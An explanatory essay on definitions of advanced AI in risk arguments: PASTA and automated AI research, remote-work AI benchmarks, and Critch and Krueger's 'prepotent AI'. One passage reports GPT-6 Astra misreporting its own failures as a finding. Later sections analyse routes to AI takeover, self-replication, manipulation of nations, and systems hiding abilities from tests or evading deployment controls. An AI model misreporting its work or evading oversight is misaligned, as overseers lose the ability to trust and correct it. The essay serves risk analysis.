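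To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative case still exceeds by a factor of about a thousand. This assumes that enough extra thought can substitute for experiments, which would be false if research needed the two in fixed proportions. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, and no amount of thinking could achieve that if more than a tenth of the work stayed at its old pace.

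*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several answers to this. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance very quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones. These are good reasons to doubt that the proportions are fixed, though the point about averages is weaker because it depends on how much each field counts. For example, a hundred years' worth of progress in mathematics with no new medicines would not much resemble the progress of the last century.

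### Can AI choose better experiments?

If AI can learn more from each experiment, slow or expensive experiments limit research less. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended tasks from AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each run, the model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time per run.

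Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 20 hours where the expert needed 40 would be rated 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, scoring 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time used, did not speed up in this way and doubled only every 14.6 months. The leading models have therefore improved much faster at reaching a given result with less chip time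 than at producing better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, and found none in which an essential component was new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% altered an existing component. The tasks may not require invention. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a different evaluation, InnovationEval, and his early answer is that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

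TasteVal also covers only part of what PASTA requires. The models did not choose which problems to work on, and they could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs.

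Even so, the trend has large implications if it carries over to research at the leading companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

### Has research at AI companies sped up?

AI companies track automated AI research as a potentially dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

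A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. Both his statement and the October finding could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute more each year just to keep progress at its old rate, which would make it a major factor without causing any acceleration. A company can also release models more often while making the same progress in a year. The October finding bears more directly on whether the loop is speeding up.

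Anthropic's experience seems different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how METR reached that figure.

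A doubling of pace could be the early stage of an accelerating loop, but it could also occur under the fixed-proportions model if AI makes half of the work instant and then can do no more. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the next doubling took more or less time than the first. That may be difficult, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

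### The rest of science

AI research is an unusually favourable case because most of it happens on computers. In other sciences, AI can save researchers a good deal of time without speeding up the slow steps. Suppose it saves a biologist seven hours of desk work in a forty-hour week. Her research would become about 1.2 times as fast if she put all the saved time back into it and could use that time to run her experiments sooner.

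She might instead end up with more hypotheses than she can test. If AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses but not to test them, thinking even faster soon adds little. The fixed-proportions example suggests this would happen early. But the bottleneck need not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that more people could move into running experiments, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and that robots could later take over the work.

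### What PASTA contributes to a risk argument

PASTA is most useful for step 2 of the argument, the claim that the system will be able to cause great harm. AI that can do all the research behind new technology can presumably do the research behind new weapons, and Karnofsky mentions bioweapons and robot armies capable of wiping people out. Even if Vinding is right and automation proceeds gradually, without an explosion, the systems could eventually design such weapons, although someone or something would still have to build them.

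Step 1, that people will build such AI, has less support. Companies have an obvious incentive to automate research, and they can do it piece by piece, since the definition allows a collection of systems. But those systems must do essentially all of the human work, and we can only forecast whether anyone will automate the last few tasks.

The definition matters for step 4, that people will deploy the AI and fail to correct it, only if progress becomes very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments and safety researchers would have similar trouble keeping up with AI that did a century of research in a decade. To show that progress will be that fast, an argument must also assume that experiments and human tasks do not hold it back, and that either λ is greater than β or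 research effort grows enormously for other reasons. But faster research might also produce better ways of finding and correcting faults in AI systems.

The definition does not support step 3, that the AI will pursue unintended ends or that people will misuse it or let it run badly. Both a collection of tools that answers scientists' questions and a group of agents with their own objectives could qualify as PASTA. Karnofsky says only that PASTA could have its own objectives, depending on the details. The definition also does not establish the catastrophe in step 5, since the same research that makes a new pathogen possible could produce the vaccine.

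## What does "AI that can do most remote work" tell a risk argument?

Some definitions of advanced AI describe remote-work AI, which could do most of the work that people can do through a computer, from science to bookkeeping and animation, at a cost competitive with their wages. Employers already put a price on this work, so it looks easier to measure than a new industrial revolution, but the definitions differ over what to count.

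### Tasks, workers and jobs

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", which includes physical work such as building, nursing and cooking as well as remote work. On a literal reading, a system that can only use a computer might therefore never qualify. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is more precise. He counts cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. The second condition takes the definition well beyond office work. The longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which the article summarises, gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include interpreting the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to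 do. Only the physical movement is excluded. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI by a much narrower set of tasks, the intellectual ones that people can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = wages earned doing that task / all wages

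An hour of a surgeon's planning therefore counts for many times more than an hour of a cleaner's. He thought the AI of 2023 could take over less than 1% of cognitive tasks on this scale. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to get from 20% to 100%.

He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. An AI system can perform the task of writing emails if it writes them as well as people do. To automate that task, AI systems would together have to write more emails than people write now, which requires enough chips to run all the copies needed.

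In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company as a new employee would, messages colleagues and works alone for weeks on a large project. AI could do 90% of the tasks in a job and still fall short of this, for example if it couldn't decide which task to do next or remember last week's instructions. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that such agents would spare companies the work of testing AI and fitting it into their routines.

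Some forecasters measure AI's capability by the share of jobs it could automate. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated how many years it would take before it was possible to automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

### One system, four answers

A small invented economy shows how much these choices matter. Suppose it contains four kinds of cognitive work, and an AI system can do two of them as well as people can:

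| Work | Hours a year | Hourly wage | Total wages | Can the AI do it? | Cost of AI per hour's worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100,000 | $80 | $8 million | Yes | $10 |
| Legal drafting | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million | Yes | $150 |
| Online tutoring | 350,000 | $20 | $7 million | No | n/a |
| On-site thinking by plumbers and nurses | 250,000 | $40 | $10 million | No | n/a |

If "most" means more than half, the answer depends on how we count:

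- By hours of remote work, the system can do 150,000 out of 500,000, or 30%.
- By wages for remote work, it can do $13 million out of $20 million, or 65%.
- By wages for remote work, but only where the AI is cheaper than a person, it can do $8 million out of $20 million, or 40%.
- By wages for all cognitive tasks, as Davidson counts them, it can do $13 million out of $30 million, or 43%.

The system is remote-work AI on only one of these counts.

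Davidson left cost out of his measure. He estimated that $10 an hour would already rent about as much computing power as a human brain has, so he expected AI to be cheaper than people at almost any task it could do. He allowed that AI might be very expensive when it could first do a task. That caveat now looks important, because Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. If the definition includes a cost limit, a system can also come to qualify just because its price falls.

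### Why the list of tasks needs a date

Suppose employers in the invented economy replace their programmers with AI. They now spend $1 million a year on software instead of $8 million, and the programmers find other work, perhaps checking what the AI produces. A new count based on current wages would no longer include software. Employers stop paying people for whatever AI does more cheaply, so AI might never be able to do most of the work people are currently paid for, however much it had already taken over. Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" for this reason, and argue that even AI that met OpenAI's definition need not cause sudden mass unemployment.

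This movement has already started in some places. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents and building tools to see what they were doing. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but the change isn't confined to AI companies. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, clients were combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

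Davidson avoids the problem by using wages from 2020, much as Karnofsky used jobs from 2016. But AI might be able to do everything on an old list while many people earn a living from work that isn't on it.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could keep ahead of AI by moving into new jobs. Electronic calculators could not do the jobs that human calculators moved into, but AI that could do all current remote work would probably have general skills and could learn the new jobs too. This seems right for AI that can do all current remote work. It is much less convincing for AI that can do 60% of it, because people would tend to move into the kinds of work that AI does worst.

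### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built a benchmark from 240 freelance projects to measure how much remote work AI can do. They started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that required physical presence, took too long to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking), or produced work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They also excluded projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, which ruled out tutoring and project management. The final projects cover 23 categories.

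Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers, who sold samples of work they had already done. Each project includes a written brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. The professionals took an average of 29 hours per project, and half of the projects cost $200 or less. One project is a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

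The AI gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The judges agreed about 94% of the time. They spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, though many early failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

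In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so weighting by price roughly halves the score. It can also change the ranking, since Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

Scores have since risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. The score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

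Improvements to the test setup explain part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the original runs had a one-hour time limit and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a critic agent that checks each piece of work and sends it back for revision. But more time and software alone did not help much, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements.

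The rise from 17.9% to 41.3% may still exaggerate how much the work improved, because a project counts only if all of it is acceptable. Suppose every project had ten parts and the AI had the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rose from 84% to 91.5%, the share of successful projects would rise from about 17% to 41%. Gradual progress of this kind would fit the findings of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The paper found that AI had mostly improved broadly and continuously, with little evidence of sudden jumps.

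### From projects to jobs

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The score ignores both the price of the projects and the cost of the AI. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project, which could be more than a freelancer charged for some of the cheaper ones. The projects are also an unusual sample. Brand and Burnham point out that most are multimedia work, because judges had to be able to see or hear the result. Each project comes with all the necessary information, and the AI can't ask questions or get feedback from a client, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client really wants and know the company's policies and strategy.

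These omissions make the Remote Labor Index easier than many jobs, but the index also leaves out a lot of work that is easier for AI. In February 2026, the best score was 4% on the index and 74% on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. Both benchmarks compare AI's work with a professional's, so the gap comes largely from the choice of tasks. The share of all remote work that AI can do could be above or below its score on the Remote Labor Index.

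Researchers at Epoch AI tested AI more realistically by giving it some of their own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria the organisation would apply to an employee. Every task still counted as a failure, because a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

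Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Their test therefore also changes as AI improves, and scores on it can be low even as AI takes over more and more office work. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. One of them was Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the freelance projects.

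Forecasts for a stricter version are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a poll about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before Fable 5.2 existed, but the strict wording probably does more to explain the late dates, since a single occupation in which AI lagged would delay the date. AI that matched ordinary professionals in most of these occupations could arrive decades earlier without contradicting the panel's forecasts.

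### What remote-work AI brings to the argument

Remote-work AI is broad by definition, which supports step 2 of the argument, the claim that the system will be able to cause great harm. People write software, manage money and negotiate contracts through computers, and a system that does these well could do a lot of damage. But Carlsmith's argument depends on abilities that bring power, such as strategy and persuasion, and AI could do most remote work, say 70% of it by wages, while being poor at both. Davidson acknowledges that his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception.

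The gap closes if AI can do all cognitive tasks and there are enough copies to replace everyone who does them. Davidson believes such AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to". That condition is step 3 of the misalignment form of the argument. Being able to do people's jobs doesn't show whether an AI meets it, because a system might do excellent work on every project without having any aim beyond the project.

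An AI that can do most remote work might not remember one task when it starts the next. Each project in the Remote Labor Index is a separate assignment, so an AI could score 100% without remembering any earlier project. A drop-in remote worker, by contrast, has to keep track of its work for weeks. This difference matters for arguments in which an AI carries out a long plan against people's wishes. Copies of one model could all share a harmful tendency without any memory, but to pursue a plan over months they would need some way to carry it from one task to the next.

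The cost condition gives employers a motive to use the AI, which supports the claim in step 4 that people will deploy it. Davidson adds that the necessary changes to the workplace should be profitable and take less than a year. The number of copies also affects whether people would notice mistakes. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Companies in that position have to rely on samples and automatic checks, which may miss the errors that matter.

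Remote-work AI does not need a body, so its physical power depends on what people and machines will do for it. It could order equipment or hire a contractor online, but someone would still have to come and do the work. Davidson's wider definition comes closer to implying physical power, because AI that can decide from second to second what a plumber should do could presumably guide a robot through the same repair. An argument that the AI could act physically without human help would need a separate premise about how many capable robots exist and who controls them.

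## What is prepotent AI, and does the definition assume the danger?

None of the definitions so far settles whether people could stop the AI. Critch and Krueger made this part of theirs. They call an AI system "prepotent", an English word for very powerful, if its deployment would change humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The change would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
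2. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should.

A "system" here is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, regardless of who made them or whether they cooperate. A single program could be prepotent, and so could a thousand programs from rival companies taken together.

### What counts as stopping it

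Under the formal definition, people must be unable to stop the change the AI causes, which may outlast the AI. If an AI designed a microbe that spread through the oceans and altered their chemistry, switching the AI off afterwards would not stop the microbe, so the AI could be prepotent even though it had an off switch. Critch's online summary of Critch and Krueger is looser, since it describes prepotent AI as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off. A system that people could stop only by shutting down every power station for a year, killing millions, would be very difficult to turn off, so it would fit the summary but not the formal definition.

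Being able to alter the change doesn't count as being able to stop it. Imagine a network of automated factories that will cover much of the world's land whatever anyone does, but that builds wherever a human committee tells it to. The network is prepotent because people can no longer choose whether it expands, only where. In some cases this remaining influence might matter a lot. The line between altering and stopping is also hard to draw. If the committee could make the factories keep replacing one another on the same small plot forever, most people would say it could stop them.

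A technology that people could stop, but don't, is not prepotent. Critch and Krueger mention that the internet has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means. Still, if everyone on Earth wanted it gone, engineers could turn off the equipment, so it isn't prepotent. The same goes for an AI system that half the world depends on and the other half wants to switch off. The obstacle there is political disagreement, which doesn't count because the definition covers only technology that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to.

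The definition leaves out some of the more believable disasters. People might see a dangerous system coming and have the means to stop it, yet argue until it was too late. That system would not be prepotent until agreement could no longer help. Critch and Krueger mention AI that leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point, but they set this case aside.

### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

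Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI. Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, roughly corresponds to their impact condition. They use "misaligned prepotent AI", or "unsurvivable" AI, for the subset of prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

| Category | What its deployment brings | What people might still be able to do |
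|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A hugely significant change to the Earth | Stop, reverse or steer the change |
| Prepotent AI | A change of this size that nobody can stop or reverse | Steer the change |
| Misaligned prepotent AI | Conditions in which humanity cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A "deployment event" happens when someone deploys a system of the relevant kind, or when a system already in use becomes one. Each category in the table is a subset of the one before it, so the events can only happen in the table's order, though two or all three could happen at once. For example, AI might transform the world for decades before people lost the ability to stop it, or ordinary software might be followed directly by a system that nobody can survive.

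A deployed system could become prepotent without its developers doing anything. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A uses a powerful AI system to manage machine-learning projects online. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks one important ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and Group A's system finds it, starts using it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system on purpose or is solely responsible for the result.

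An AI system can move from one category to another without changing, because the categories compare its effects with what humanity can cope with. If a war destroyed much of humanity's capacity to respond, a system that people could previously have survived might become unsurvivable.

"Misaligned" normally means that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, but Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive it. By this test, a prepotent AI that kept everyone alive in permanent misery would not be misaligned, but one that killed everyone because its developers wanted it to would be. Critch and Krueger list malice and indifference among the reasons why people might deploy such a system. They chose this test because people disagree so much that it is very hard to say what alignment with all of humanity would mean, and much easier to agree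 that extinction is bad. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's account of the agenda, calls the boundary clear but "maybe overly restrictive". In a risk argument, calling a system misaligned prepotent AI already asserts the catastrophe in step 5.

### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger think it is probably possible in principle to build prepotent AI. Humans are a product of evolution, and there is no obvious reason why our ability to control our surroundings should be the greatest that physics allows. Critch and Krueger give three examples of abilities that might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

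One is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in original research and engineering. This is a higher bar than PASTA, which only has to do the work people now do. A technologically autonomous system might build prepotent systems if directed to by whatever sets its priorities. It could also become prepotent itself by expanding its activities in the physical world, leaving people as powerless as wild animals are against human industry. The comparison fits the definition because wild animals could not stop human industry even if they all acted together.

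Fast replication could also make AI prepotent. AI might copy itself and use up physical resources before people could intervene, which Critch and Krueger compare to the spread of a virus. Getting past an immune system is a narrow problem, so AI that overwhelmed humanity's defences in a similar way could be prepotent without general intelligence.

How much this takes depends on how fast the machines replicate relative to how fast people respond. If the machines double in number every week and people need ten weeks to organise, people will face about a thousand times as many machines as they first noticed. If the machines double once a year, their number will grow by only about 14% in those ten weeks.

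But AI would have a harder task than the virus. People can study an unfamiliar machine, invent new weapons against it and cut off its electricity, none of which an immune system can do. A virus also finds everything it needs inside a cell, whereas machines need mines, factories and power. Software can copy itself in seconds, but only onto computers that already exist. A narrow replicator would therefore probably need either a world that had already automated most of its industry or an ability to overcome one human countermeasure after another, and that ability looks less narrow the more the countermeasures vary.

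The remaining example is social skill, which AI might use to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or little by little. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to one man's influential use of language at a time of geopolitical unrest. The Holocaust is good evidence that persuasion can lead to enormous harm, but poor evidence that persuasion can be unstoppable, because other countries defeated Hitler's Germany by force.

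Suppose an AI rules only because it has convinced everyone that it should. If people could take back control once they all changed their minds, the AI is not prepotent, however secure its position looks. It becomes prepotent only once people have handed over so much, such as weapons, power stations and the skills to run them, that they could no longer take back control even if they all wanted to.

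The list isn't complete. Critch and Krueger also describe, for example, an economy of automated companies that could keep growing without any humans.

### The Human Fragility Argument

The definition of prepotence doesn't say whether the change would be good or bad. To connect it to extinction, Critch and Krueger offer what they call the Human Fragility Argument. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

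1. Humans can survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth are outside that range.
3. A prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and nobody could stop it.
4. If nobody makes an effort to keep the system safe for humans, the state it produces will be more or less an arbitrary one.
5. So deploying a prepotent AI without such an effort would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

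Familiar facts support premise 1. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and suitable temperature, air pressure and radiation levels. Machines already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars, where people would need other machines to keep them alive. Premise 3 follows from the definition.

Premise 2 is true if it covers every physically possible state, but the Earth starts out survivable, and small changes would probably leave it so. Large changes might too. The impact condition requires a change at least as large as the one humanity has made, which humans have so far survived, though many other species have not. Critch and Krueger answer that changes that are harmless at first can compound until one of the conditions humans need to survive fails. The chance that at least one condition fails is much higher than the chance that any particular one does. With ten conditions and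 an independent 10% chance of losing each, the chance of losing at least one is about 65%. If safety work reduced each chance to 1%, the total would fall to about 10%. The conditions are unlikely to be fully independent, because a system that protected the air would probably protect the water too.

Premise 4 is the weakest because nobody deploys arbitrary systems. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system with an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who landed on it. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would also be useless or poisonous as medicine, yet most medicines sold in pharmacies are neither, because companies choose what to make, regulators test it and patients refuse things that make them ill. Developers and buyers likewise choose among AI systems, and they have as much reason as anyone else to reject those that would make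 Earth uninhabitable.

Critch himself expects this kind of selection to matter a good deal. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he argued that a company can't ship a very powerful system it can't align with even one user, because the system won't do what anybody wants. Krueger disagreed, writing in a comment on the Alignment Newsletter that economic incentives would not solve the problem well enough or soon enough. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, pointed out that governments and regulators already try to prevent things that could plausibly cause extinction. He was discussing harm from many systems acting together, but the point applies here too.

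Selection by buyers is less reassuring for AI than for medicines, however. A mining company will choose the system that digs ore most cheaply, and it won't pay for a slow change in the atmosphere. Buyers can also judge a system only by how it behaves before it becomes prepotent. A pharmacy can recall a medicine that turns out to be harmful, but by definition nobody can undo what a prepotent system does. Selection may even favour dangerous features. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the usual reasons for expecting superhuman AI to have goals, including that goal-directed behaviour is probably valuable economically, before she looks for holes in them.

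Critch and Krueger anticipate much of this. They accept that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the system comes, and that this distribution depends on how much coordinated effort humanity puts into safety. They decline to estimate how much effort would be enough. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems with tightly linked parts. They also cite research on well-run organisations that have operated hazardous technology for decades without an incident.

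Decades without an accident may not be enough in this case, because a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. An organisation with that level of risk could easily go thirty years without an accident and seem very safe.

The argument is therefore strong against deploying a prepotent system without trying to make it safe. It gives no probability of extinction for the case we would most like to know about, in which developers tried hard to make the system safe.

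### Does "unstoppable" assume the conclusion?

*The Need for Better Terminology* concludes that nobody should build prepotent AI, because building it would by definition mean losing control, even if nobody died. A sceptic could agree that this is true by definition, but object that arguments about AI risk are supposed to show that people might lose control, and the meaning of "prepotent" already includes that loss.

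Whether the objection succeeds depends on how someone uses the word. An unsinkable ship can't sink, by definition, but calling a ship unsinkable doesn't show that it is. Similarly, nobody could stop a prepotent AI, by definition, but that is no evidence that any AI will be prepotent. Someone who starts an argument with "once prepotent AI exists" and goes on to describe how helpless people would be has assumed that such AI will exist, which is the claim that most needs support.

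In the five-step argument, using the definition of prepotent AI makes step 4 easier to support and step 1 harder. Step 4 includes the claim that people will fail to correct the system when things go wrong. For prepotent AI, this is nearly true by definition, except that people may still be able to steer it. But step 1, the claim that people will build a system of this kind, now has to include the claim that nobody could stop it. If the chance that prepotent AI ever exists is 2%, and the chance of extinction if it does is 90%, the overall risk is 1.8%. Raising the 90% to 95% would hardly change this, whereas a good argument for raising the 2% to 20% would make the estimated risk ten times as large.

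Older arguments try to establish what Critch and Krueger put into the definition. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument that an AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. On this reconstruction, any intelligent system will come to seek more intelligence as a means to its other goals. If improving the system isn't too difficult, the result will be an intelligence explosion, which will probably give the system the decisive advantage. Someone who doubts the conclusion can object to any of these steps.

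Karnofsky has argued for a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. As *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* recounts, he asks readers to imagine that a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours, is trying to bring down civilisation from another planet using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about that, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs with human-like skills and the same aim. This argument too could be wrong, because the AIs might not share an aim, or people might be able to shut down the computers they run on. But it gives reasons to expect AI to be hard to stop, which a definition can't do.

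The three routes are the beginnings of arguments like these. To complete the replication argument, someone would have to show that people will build machines that copy themselves without human help, that the copies will spread faster than people can respond, and that cutting off their power or materials won't work. Each claim could be false, so the conclusion wouldn't be true by definition. Critch and Krueger don't attempt this. They say their main goal is not to show that an existential catastrophe is likely, and they use prepotence mainly to sort the ways one could happen. The objection therefore doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to anyone who cites their definition as evidence that the risk is high.

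### Recognising prepotence before deployment

Nobody can test directly whether a system is prepotent, because that would mean deploying it and having all of humanity try to stop it. If they failed, the result would come too late to be useful.

Developers could instead test for abilities that could help make a system prepotent, such as copying itself, carrying out original research or talking people into giving up things they value. Doing badly at all of these is fairly good evidence that a system isn't prepotent at the moment, as long as the tests bring out everything it can do. Doing well at one of them wouldn't show that it is prepotent, because that also depends on how well the rest of the world could respond. A correct negative result can also go out of date, as Group A's would in the example above when Group B published its algorithm.

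The tests may not reveal all of a system's abilities. Suppose developers try fifty versions of a system and discard any that displays an alarming ability. The versions they keep will include any that have the ability but did not display it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Critch and Krueger also consider that a system able to plan and reason about people might learn to get around measures meant to prevent the deployment of prepotent AI, because those measures interfere with its assigned objective.

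Failing to recognize that a system is prepotent makes other failures more likely. If developers think their system can affect only one company, they will design its safety measures for one company, and those measures may do nothing to protect the atmosphere or the food supply. The comparison with an arbitrary planet is more convincing in this case, because neither the developers nor the buyers chose the system for the effects that now matter.

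Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent. They also make a more modest proposal, listed in *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* as "capacity oversight criteria". These would describe the capacities a research group would need to develop prepotent AI, and governments could use them to decide which groups to audit. This avoids judging each system, but criteria based on the methods known when they were written might miss a group that had found an easier way.

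### Could an unstoppable AI be good for people?

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a prepotent AI that keeps humanity safe is logically possible. Some people might even want one, because it could prevent anyone from building a more dangerous system, and a tyrant who stole it might be unable to use it for his own purposes.

A permanent worldwide ban on prepotent AI would not need an enforcer that nobody could overrule. The ban has to be strong enough to stop the minority who would break it, but it can still be open to repeal if everyone agrees. An enforcer of that kind fails the unstoppability condition, so the need for one does not make prepotent AI unavoidable.

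The Alignment Newsletter reports that Critch dislikes the idea of a protective AI that humanity cannot stop. If its designers made a mistake and the system were misaligned in his sense, everyone would die, so he would prefer that people always keep control of the systems they deploy. Critch and Krueger likewise ask why anyone should take the risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

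Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the podcast Clearer Thinking that true superintelligence would not be controllable, and compared the idea of controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors. He thinks we would probably need such systems to be aligned in order to survive. If he is right, beneficial AI that isn't prepotent would have to stop short of superintelligence, which still leaves room for a great deal of useful AI.

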